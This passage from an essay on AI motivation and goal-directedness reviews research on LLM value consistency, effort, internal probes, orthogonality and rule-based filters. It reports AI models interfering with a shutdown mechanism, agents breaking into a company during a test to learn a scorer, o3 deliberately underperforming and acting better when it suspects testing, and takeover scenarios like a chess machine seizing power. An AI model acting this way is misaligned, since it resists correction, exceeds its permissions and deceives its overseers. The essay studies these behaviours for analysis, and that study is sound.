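where $B$ is the number of times a model rejected a value in both tasks and $M$ is the number of conflicts. The score ignores the many cases in which a model accepted the value both times. GPT-4o mini had the highest average score, 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo the lowest, 0.18, although their rates of conflict were 15% and 19%.

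The scores can still be used to work out how often a model acted on its disagreement with a value, which the rates of conflict don't show. When GPT-3.5 Turbo disagreed with a value, it chose the action that rejected the value only about one time in ten. GPT-4o mini did so about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 usually made the opposite error. In 903 of its 1,106 conflicts, it endorsed a value and then chose the action that rejected it.

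Some of these conflicts may come from how the researchers worded the actions. In a religious setting in the United States, a model that had endorsed loyalty chose to criticise members of its group publicly when it disagreed with them. A loyal person might do the same. A more basic problem is that the models only chose between descriptions of actions rather than acting, so the experiment compares two kinds of statement.

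Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, used more specific scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. The matching scenarios had a nurse or an engineer walk into a room and made the model choose "she" or "he" for the next sentence. For each principle, Gu and colleagues calculated

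$$D = |P(\text{principle} \mid \text{context}) - P(\text{principle})|$$

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases and follows it in five of ten scenarios, then $D$ is 0.4. $D$ averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. GPT-4.1 deviated most on questions about reciprocity (0.62 on average) and least on questions about fairness (0.20).

Some of these deviations are not inconsistencies. One general question asks whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, and the scenarios then ask the model to choose a partner in the role of "Peter" or "Kate". Someone can think that most people care more about looks without sharing that preference. Another question asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one of its scenarios, a car can avoid five pedestrians only by hitting two others, and someone could answer "yes" to the general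 question and still refuse to swerve.

Gu and colleagues suggest that a model infers from the context which principle applies, so a small change in the scenario can change which principle it uses. In Dietrich and List's theory of choice, context can similarly change which features of an option motivate a person. If Gu and colleagues are right, a model's answer to a general question is little help in predicting what it will do unless we also know which features of a situation it responds to.

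### Letting models decline to choose

If someone asked Ruth whether she values honesty more than kindness, she might reasonably say that it depends. Both studies forced the models to choose an action, and Gu and colleagues also required a yes or no answer to the general question. We can't tell from a forced answer whether a model has a firm preference or none at all.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how closely language models' choices match the values they state. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which the possible actions served different values. This produced two rankings of the values for each model, one from its statements and one from its choices. A correlation of 1 between the rankings would mean they were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and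 −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation varied widely from model to model. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But when they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

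The rise suggests that part of the gap in earlier studies came from treating arbitrary answers as values. The later fall is harder to interpret because some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, leaving few choices to build a ranking from. A low correlation in that condition is therefore weak evidence that the models act against their stated values. It may only mean that they have no fixed order of values to act on.

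Even the link between capability and consistency depends on the method. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models tended to make choices that matched their stated values more closely when the researchers allowed neutral answers only to the questions about values. When the researchers allowed no neutral answers, there was no clear relationship between capability and consistency.

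Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This reminder rarely improved the match between the model's ranking and its choices, and it consistently worsened the match for the Claude models. That is surprising if the rankings describe what the models aim at, though a list of 16 values may be too long to apply. In earlier work by another group, the same kind of reminder improved the match by about 23% with three values but by only about 4% with six.

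### Effort and ability

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

$$GD = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c \in \Pi_c} E[R_{\pi_c}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

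Here $R$ is how well the task goes, $\pi$ is what the system does, $\pi_0$ is acting at random, and $\Pi_c$ contains every way a system with the same abilities could act. A score of 1 means the system did as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. One model can measure blocks well enough to reach 17 cm but builds a tower of only 16 cm, so its score is $(16 - 15)/(17 - 15) = 0.5$. Another model measures less accurately and could reach 16 cm at best. If it also builds a 16 cm tower, its score is 1, because it did as well as its measuring ability allowed.

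To find out what a model can do, Everitt and colleagues tested it separately on parts of the task. In the tower task, each measurement of a block is off by a random amount, typically about 10% of the block's height, so a good estimate requires several measurements. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated which two blocks it would choose if it made errors of the same size while building. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build such towers while the program sometimes replaced its actions with random ones and interrupted it with text from Wikipedia.

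Most of the eight models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build something afterwards than when it only had to estimate a height. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer conversations didn't explain the drop. GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects the model and not only the task.

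After measuring each block once, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, said that it would go ahead for now, and built a worse tower than it could have. This looks a lot like weakness of will, but a Humean would say that a stronger aim won. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would give a model something like a competing aim. The model need not have lost its aim of building a good tower, just as Salamone's rats had not lost interest in food when their dopamine was low and they worked less for pellets. The score measures how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so a model with a low score may still be pursuing some other goal very effectively.

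The method also assumes that models try hard when given each part of a task on its own. If a model took too few measurements even when its only task was to estimate a height, it would seem less able than it is, so its score would be too high. All the tasks involved stacking blocks, so it is unclear whether the models would rank the same way on other kinds of tasks.

### Reported motivation

When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did somewhat better but still performed far below its abilities. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

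Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models' answers were quite stable from one conversation to the next. They tended to give coding tasks high ratings, and they gave repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, low ratings. All five models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were already old when the study appeared.

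The ratings were related to what the models did in separate conversations. Another language model graded their work, and the correlation between ratings and grades was 0.33. It was 0.41 when the models instead rated their motivation after doing the task, in the same conversation as their answer. Ratings also went with longer answers, though more weakly. When Nahum and colleagues offered pairs of tasks and a model picked the same one both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the alternative. (They stopped each model as soon as it had chosen, so this measures the choice and not whether the model would have followed through.)

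Differences in ability could explain much of this. The tasks included physical actions that a language model can't perform and requests that it would probably refuse. Low ratings and poor grades on such tasks would be correlated even if motivation affected neither. Unlike Everitt and colleagues' formula, these correlations don't correct for ability.

Changing the instructions while keeping the task the same is a better test. Nahum and colleagues added prompts such as a promise of \$1,000 for success, or a warning that the task was probably too hard and there was "no point in trying hard". The encouraging prompts consistently raised the models' ratings but had mixed effects on effort and quality. The discouraging prompts lowered ratings, effort and quality.

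If the motivation that models report drove their effort, raising it should have raised effort more reliably. A simpler explanation for the effect of the discouraging prompts is that the models tend to go along with whatever a prompt suggests. A model like this will try less hard after reading that trying is pointless, and it will probably also rate its motivation low, but neither response need cause the other.

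Nahum and colleagues also asked 162 people how motivated a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the answers about humans and at 0.39 with the answers about AI systems. Participants expected humans, but not AI systems, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter, yet the models gave it high ratings. Since a language model can't do that work, these ratings most likely come from what people have written about it. The models may therefore be describing human motivation more than anything that guides their own behaviour.

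### Evidence from inside the models

A person who walks away from the station because her map is wrong is still trying to get there, but an observer who can't see the map might conclude that she isn't. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to examine a model's internal representation of its surroundings as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, move through mazes one step at a time towards a goal square. The model could see the whole maze as text.

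Arghal and colleagues first tested how GPT-OSS-20B behaved in mazes. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Langosco and colleagues' agents had collected useless keys because training had rewarded them for opening chests, but Arghal and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

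Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, which are small networks, to recover information about the maze from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Using activations recorded before the model began to reason, the best probe identified what was in each square about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the probe's reconstruction. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor picture of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

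The test is ingenious, but the 58% is hard to interpret. In an open maze, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so even a badly mistaken map would make some wrong moves look right by chance. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves no better overall than the real maze did. The model may therefore have used an accurate map that the probes decoded badly. To check whether the activations affected the model's behaviour, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of them with activations from a run in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, did not change its moves.

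In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) found better evidence that internal states influence a model's answers. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with a false hint, such as "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" (The right answer is Paris.) While the model reasoned, they copied its activations into a second run of the same model, which had to describe what they represented. They used how often "Paris" appeared in these descriptions as a measure of how strongly the model believed that Paris was the answer.

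Subtracting the strength of the false answer from that of the true one gives a number between −1 and 1. In Gemma, this number fell from 0.45 without a hint to −0.35 with one. In Llama, it fell from 0.61 to 0.21, so the true answer remained stronger. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues artificially strengthened the answer that a model had not chosen, its final scores shifted towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. A shift counted even if the model's answer stayed the same.

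It is less clear that the measure tracks belief. An instruction to treat the user as absolutely authoritative lowered Gemma's number to −0.49, while an instruction to trust its own knowledge left it at about zero. An employee whose manager tells her to accept whatever customers say can comply without changing her mind. The measure may partly reflect the answer the model is preparing to give rather than what it believes.

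Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether the models could report these states. They showed each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how strong one of its competing answers had been, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new questions. On factual questions, both models were right between 42% and 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On questions about what a pronoun referred to, Llama did barely better than guessing. When the researchers inserted activations for the false answer into Gemma without changing the text, it rated that answer as strong on 47% of factual questions, up from 17%. So its reports depended at least partly on its internal state, which Nahum and colleagues could not show for reports of motivation.

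On the Humean theory, action needs a desire as well as a belief. Arghal and colleagues' probes found where the goal square was, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured which answer was strongest. In both experiments the aim came from the prompt, and neither experiment identified a state that made the model pursue it. A Humean would expect such a state to exist. An opponent could say that recognising what the prompt asks for is enough for the model to act.

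### Whether goal-directedness is there to be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internals. Like Dennett, many researchers attribute a goal to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour. But several goals may predict the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that will stop it being hungry. We can swap the cheese for another food to find out, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested.

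Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where searching for cheese is no more successful than wandering about. They think that Everitt and colleagues' method could avoid some problems of this kind, because it compares an agent with what it is able to achieve. In this maze, however, the best the mouse can do is no better than acting at random, so the formula would divide by zero. That seems the right result, since a task whose outcome nobody can affect gives no information about who is trying.

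Goals can be hard to find by looking inside a system, because two systems can pursue the same goal by quite different mechanisms, and a goal may depend partly on the world outside. For example, a mouse that registers only "something yellow" might still be looking for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights (its learned numerical settings) which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they infer that networks don't store goals in any standard form. But they gave the classifier raw weights from many separate networks, which are much harder to interpret than activations from a single model, so the result is only weak evidence against Arghal and colleagues' probes.

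Rajcic and Søgaard are right that researchers choose which goal to test for and what to compare the system with, but the system's behavior then determines the result. Everitt and colleagues' models measured blocks fewer times when they had a tower to build, and that result doesn't depend on anyone's view of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is stronger against claims that a model ranks values in a certain order, because Mahajan and colleagues could make the match between stated and chosen values appear or disappear by adding two possible answers.

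### Testing rival motives

In practice, people usually need to decide between only two or three of the goals that fit a system's behaviour, and these can differ greatly in how worrying they are. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

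Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda showed in 2025 how to test such alternatives. Language models had interfered with a mechanism that was going to shut them down before they finished their tasks, which looked like self-preservation. But their instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the tasks or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped interfering. A model that wanted above all to keep running would have had the same motive to resist under either set of instructions, although it might have complied to avoid suspicion.

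## What the views imply for the design of goal-directed machines

The models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested stopped interfering with their shutdown once their instructions specified which of two aims came first. How to design a machine that doesn't need such an instruction added later depends on what moves an agent. If only desires move agents, the designer should concentrate on the machine's goals. If Bratman is right about intentions, the machine also needs a way to stick to its plans. If Nagel or Scanlon is right, the machine should respond to reasons that its goals don't cover.

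### Knowing what is good and pursuing it

Suppose the pharmacy's system becomes so good at medicine that it can predict which customers will overdose, and it knows that pharmacists think it wrong to supply them. If the Humean theory of motivation is true of machines, this knowledge won't stop it from approving Tom's request unless it also wants to prevent overdoses, or wants something else that refusing him would help achieve. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) concludes that good goals will not appear on their own as a system gets smarter, so designers have to build the system to pursue them.

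The best-known form of this idea is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be extremely intelligent in this sense and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

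Soares's stamp robot makes the thesis easy to believe. One part of its program predicts what will happen and another part counts stamps. We could change either part without changing the other, for example by improving the predictions or by making the robot count grains of sand instead. Trained networks may not have such separate parts, since a language model learns both knowledge and habits of choice from the same text.

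The thesis is only about which combinations are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the use of this theoretical possibility to support a much stronger claim about how likely hostile AI is. The criticism seems fair. To know which goals machines will probably have, we need evidence about training, such as the experiments on CoinRun and o3.

Bostrom uses Hume to answer one objection. Someone might think that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is good, and that the discovery would motivate it. If beliefs can't motivate by themselves, this is a mistake. But Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on Hume, and he describes three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate:

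- The machine might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation that comes from its beliefs.
- A machine might become as intelligent as we like without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- It might be possible to build a powerful machine so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires, and to point it at any goal.

Most of Hume's opponents could accept the first possibility, since a reason can move someone and still be outweighed by another motive. But Nagel and Darwall think that recognising a reason can also produce new desires. If they are right, an overriding desire would have to persist through everything the machine learned, and Bostrom doesn't show that a desire can be that stable.

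The second possibility depends on what it takes to acquire the beliefs. Bostrom considers the view that there are objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully understands them is moved to comply. He replies that full understanding might require some faculty that a brilliant planner lacks. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any he will have on a future Tuesday. He would arrange to be in agony on Tuesday to avoid a mild pain on Monday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be superb at planning and prediction.

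These replies work largely because Bostrom defines intelligence to exclude whatever part of rationality might correct a person's goals. That definition is reasonable if we want to know what a machine could do to us, but it also led to his critics' main objection.

### Whether an intelligent machine would revise its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom defines it but object to an argument that relies on it. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon think this doesn't follow, because the first premise is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second is about purely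 instrumental intelligence.

Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. In one well-known scenario, a computer told to play the best possible chess seizes electricity supplies and kills everyone who might turn it off. To think of this, it would have to stop treating the chessboard as its whole world. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do that wouldn't also ask whether chess was worth it. They find it arbitrary to suppose that their imagined Go program could work out that it should bribe its opponent, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

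Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A machine that compares two goals needs a standard, and its only standard is its current goal. If that goal is to make paperclips and the machine considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will compare the goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will nearly always keep its current goal.

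Häggström thinks the Go program could certainly consider the idea that keeping a promise is better when everything else is equal. But if "better" means "wins more games of Go", the idea is false, and an intelligent machine would reject it, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" refers to some standard outside the machine's goals, such as the Ten Commandments, the machine could agree that keeping promises is better without caring about it.

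Häggström's second answer is more convincing than his first. A Go program that had read enough could use the word "better" as we do, whatever its own goals were. The dispute then depends on whether believing that something is better would motivate the program, which is the subject of the Humean theory of motivation. Häggström accepts this, and says his argument fails if there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and learning it compels the agent to comply. He doubts that all three conditions hold but gives this some probability.

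If Roskies is right that patients with frontal damage keep their moral beliefs but lose the inclination to act on them, the patients are evidence against the last of these conditions. Müller and Cannon consider a machine with moral insight and no moral motivation, but they suspect it might have no motivation of any kind, and ask whether it would then be dangerous. They overlook the worrying case of a machine that is unmoved by morality but strongly motivated to do something else, such as win at Go. EVR, a patient with frontal damage, could no longer hold down a job, but such a machine could still pursue its goal effectively.

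The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch to it. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. This reply also has a weakness, because we can always attribute such a goal to a machine after it has switched. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that machines can have stable final goals. We can check whether the stamp robot has one by reading its program. For a language model whose ranking of values changes when it is allowed to answer "depends", we don't know whether there is a final goal to protect.

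Even a machine with a definite goal might have reason to change it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives an example in which a machine promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the machine gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. If Alice can see the machine's goals, though, the machine can rewrite them so that breaking the promise would be worse for it than giving the reward. She will then believe the promise, and the machine will do better *by its old goals* than if it had kept them. This works only if the way others treat the machine affects its goals and they can see at least part of those goals. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would not have this reason to change its goals.

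Miller and his co-authors count this as a counterexample to a strong version of orthogonality, the view that almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is stable in any environment. A Humean has no reason to object, because the machine's old goal leads it to adopt the new one, as Sinhababu's theory requires of any desire that changes through reasoning. But afterwards the machine will pay Alice, even though it would have cheated under its old goal. It has made its future conduct reliable by changing what it wants, whereas on Bratman's theory people can often make theirs reliable just by forming an intention.

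### Machines with plans

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes software that stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately, a design based partly on Bratman's theory. One of its examples is OASIS, an air traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. OASIS ran up to seventy or eighty programs at once, including one for each arriving aircraft and others that modelled the wind and worked out the landing order.

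The wind can change while a system is calculating the best landing order, or while the aircraft are following it. Under decision theory, the system would recalculate after every change, but this takes time, and conditions could change again meanwhile. An ordinary computer program would finish carrying out its first answer even if the wind had made it useless. Rao and Georgeff wanted a compromise, so they added a component that stores the system's intentions, meaning what it has decided to do. The system's beliefs are its information about the world, and its desires are its objectives, which may conflict.

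The software repeats a simple loop:

1. It reads the latest events and lists the options they create.
2. It selects some of these options and adds them to its intentions.
3. If an intention calls for an action now, it performs the action.
4. It takes in any new events from outside.
5. It drops desires and intentions that it has fulfilled, and those that have become impossible.

Reasoning through every option from first principles would take too long, so the practical versions use a library of plans that people wrote in advance. Each plan specifies an event that triggers it, the conditions under which it can run, and a series of steps. For instance, an aircraft could arrive on time by flying low at full speed, but the plans in OASIS included only the most fuel-efficient routes.

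The designer also has to decide when the system may give up an intention. A *blindly committed* agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its plan. A *single-minded* agent lets new beliefs overturn the plan, and an *open-minded* one lets new desires overturn it too. The part of OASIS that ordered the landings was single-minded. It kept to its sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it believed the next one couldn't arrive at its assigned time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still be on time, it didn't recalculate.

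This choice matters for safety. Suppose the pharmacy's system is halfway through a large order of painkillers when the owner decides to stock fewer of them. A single-minded system would finish the order because it is still possible to do so. An open-minded system would stop, but it would also stop for anyone else who could change its desires, so the owner would have to control who can do that.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes before they disappear. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly because they wasted less time on planning, but cautious agents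 did better when it changed quickly because they noticed sooner that a hole had gone or a better one had appeared.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a hole is ten moves away, each move takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans only once, so it needs $2 + 10 = 12$ units to reach the hole. The cautious agent plans again before every move, so it needs $10 \times (2 + 1) = 30$. If the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent reaches it in time. But if the hole disappears after 5, the bold agent keeps walking to where it was until time 12, while the cautious agent can switch to another hole the next time it plans.

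So the best degree of commitment depends on how fast the world changes and how long planning takes. Rao and Georgeff conclude from this work that a system can safely reconsider less often if it can immediately detect important changes. That is a large assumption outside a simulated grid. The pharmacy's system would have to distinguish a customer's new prescription, which matters, from a new telephone number, which doesn't.

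Rao and Georgeff show how to derive these intentions from a decision tree, a diagram of possible choices and events. The probabilities in the tree become beliefs, the payoffs become desires, and the best paths become intentions. A Humean might therefore say that intentions add nothing to beliefs and desires, since an intention is the stored result of an expected utility calculation. But that result can outlast the beliefs and desires that produced it. When the wind changes, OASIS may stick to a landing order that its current information no longer supports, and someone who knew only its current beliefs and desires would predict the wrong order.

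Bratman's description of OASIS is more accurate than one that credits it with a further desire to finish what it has started. When Ruth sticks to a plan, it is hard to show that she has no such desire. But we can read OASIS's program, and between reconsiderations it doesn't weigh finishing the plan against anything. The Humean has a stronger case about the *reason* for building machines like this. Designers choose a degree of commitment because it helps the machine better achieve the goals they gave it, and that commitment does nothing to improve a bad goal.

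### Reasons that rule options out

Scanlon's department chair leaves his wish to hire a friend out of the decision instead of weighing it. Most machines that learn from rewards cannot do this, because every consideration affects a single total. One common way to make them behave ethically is to add a reward for good conduct or a penalty for bad conduct.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a narrow bridge with someone standing on it. Crossing at once earns 10 points more than waiting, but there is a 10% chance of knocking the person into the river, which carries a penalty of 50 points. The expected advantage of crossing is $10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 5$ points, so the robot crosses. With a penalty of 200 points it would wait, since $10 - 0.1 \times 200 = -10$. But if the parcel were urgent enough for crossing at once to earn 30 points more than waiting, the robot would cross even with the 200-point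 penalty, since $30 - 0.1 \times 200 = 10$.

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose a robot that filters its options before it compares them. Designers label each situation with its morally relevant facts, such as $B$, that a person is on the bridge, and $D$, that a person is drowning. The robot also has rules that connect these facts to obligations:

$$\delta_1: B \rightarrow \text{wait} \qquad \delta_2: D \rightarrow \text{rescue} \qquad \delta_1 < \delta_2$$

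The last formula means that the rescue rule has priority. If only $B$ is true, the robot must wait. If both are true and it can reach the drowning person without using the bridge, it must respect both rules. If the person on the bridge blocks the way to the person in the water, no next step satisfies both rules. The rescue rule then defeats the other, and the robot must attempt the rescue even though it will push someone off the bridge. If the rules had no order of priority, the robot would pick one at random.

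The filter then blocks every action that conflicts with the surviving obligations. If $A_{\text{ok}}(s)$ is the set of actions it allows in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the robot expects after action $a$, the robot in effect chooses

$$\arg\max_{a \,\in\, A_{\text{ok}}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

An urgent parcel raises $Q$ for crossing but can't put crossing back in the set.

The robot learns its rules from a "moral judge", a person or program that says what it should have done and why. If the robot ignores a drowning person because it has no rule about drowning, the judge tells it that the drowning was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds that rule. The judge can teach it priorities in the same way.

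Baum and his co-authors left testing for later. Dargasz (2025) built a first version in her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Her version uses a filter to stop the robot from pushing people off the bridge and a separately trained network to carry out rescues. She reports that in simulated bridge worlds the robot learned its reasons from a programmed judge and acted on the obligations it inferred. She also discusses the objection that such rules ignore the consequences of actions and the likelihood of those consequences. For example, a robot that always puts rescue first would push someone off the bridge to try to save a person it had almost no chance of saving.

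In the original proposal, the designers specify by hand which facts are morally relevant and which actions could begin a rescue. In a larger world, much of the difficulty would lie in getting the robot to work these out for itself. A household robot, for example, would have to recognize that a silent child in a swimming pool might be drowning.

### Whether a filter is another desire

Scanlon's opponents say the chair has a strong aversion to favouring his friends. We can describe the robot similarly. If we removed the filter and gave every forbidden action a value of minus infinity at the moment of choice, the robot would behave exactly the same. So we can't tell from its choice on any one occasion whether it is excluding an option or is overwhelmingly averse to it.

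A robot's behaviour over time can show more clearly whether it has a desire or only a filter. A robot that wanted people not to drown would watch the river, and might put up a railing. A robot with a filter is still trying only to deliver parcels quickly, and rescues slow it down. If it learns with the filter in place and can choose between two routes, it may come to prefer the one where it sees fewer people in the water. It never disobeys a rule that applies to it, but it has a motive to avoid learning that the rule applies. On Sinhababu's account, someone who wanted people not to drown would behave quite differently, so redescribing the filter as a desire, as a Humean would, gives the wrong prediction here.

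The robot is still not a good model of what Nagel had in mind. Its rules, like his rules of inference, need no premise about what it wants, but he thinks that people respond to reasons that exist even if nobody teaches them. If the judge had taught the robot that a person on the bridge was a reason to speed up, it would have learned this just as readily. Baum and colleagues therefore distinguish an action that the robot's own reasons support from one that the real reasons support. The filter ensures only that the robot's own reasons support its actions, and whether the real reasons also support them depends on the judge.

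### Standards in place of preferences

Another proposal changes the developers' goal but leaves open how the machine works. Many developers try to make a system do what people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this is a poor target because preferences change over time and with the situation, and are not basic to how people's minds work or to what people ought to do. It proposes that an AI assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and more specialised systems the standards of their own tasks. On this view, when people judge one answer to be less harmful than another, their judgement is evidence about the standard of harmlessness but does not set it.

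Tom would prefer to get his next prescription early, and the owner might prefer to sell it to him. A good pharmacist would refuse both. Under the proposal, the developer could still learn from what Tom and the owner choose, but their choices wouldn't settle what the system should do.

This is mainly a disagreement with the Humean theory of *reasons*. It is compatible with the Humean theory of motivation, because a developer could give the system a strong desire to be a good pharmacist, which is a better aim than pleasing the customer. The developer would still need to decide whose idea of a good pharmacist to use. If the system learned the standard only from people's ratings, it might also learn to please the raters, much as o3 seems to have learned to satisfy its grader.

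### Training models on reasons

Developers of language models have begun to train them on explanations as well as examples of good behaviour. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution gives reasons for most of its guidance, and Anthropic hopes that a model that understands these reasons will handle cases that no rule covers. It also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Anthropic wants its models to treat these as limits on what they may do rather than weigh them against other considerations. The constitution therefore combines reasons that a model should balance with exclusions like those in the bridge robot's filter, although training can only make a model likely to respect an exclusion.

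In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on OpenAI's models. They trained the models to decide what to do only after reasoning from written principles against deceiving people or secretly breaking rules. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. o3's rate of covert actions, such as deliberately doing badly on a test, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

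This is a large improvement, but it is unclear how much of it the principles caused. The models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that models behaved better when they believed this. The training might also have taught the models to cite the principles because graders reward it. A model that writes "I must not deceive the user" and then doesn't deceive him may be acting on that thought, or training may have produced the thought and the honesty largely independently.

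One way to investigate is to test a system on cases where a rule applies but the reason for it does not. Suppose developers train the pharmacy's system to refuse early repeat prescriptions and explain that the rule is meant to prevent overdoses. A customer then shows that a flood destroyed her tablets. A system that had learned only the rule would refuse her, while one that had learned the reason should treat her differently from Tom, or at least ask a pharmacist to decide. Developers could run many such cases on models trained with and without the explanation to measure how much difference it makes.

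Even a clear success wouldn't refute the Humean. If the system helps the flooded customer and refuses Tom, it may recognise the danger of an overdose as a reason, or training may have given it a desire to prevent overdoses and it believes that only Tom is at risk. To tell which, developers would need to know whether the system already favoured preventing overdoses before anyone explained why it should. Evidence of this kind was missing in Roberta's case, but developers are better placed to get it than Darwall was, because they can save a copy of the model before the explanation and test it.

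| If this view is right | The designer must supply | The machine can fail because |
|---|---|---|
| Only desires move an agent | A goal worth pursuing | It pursues the wrong goal skilfully, and knowing better doesn't correct it |
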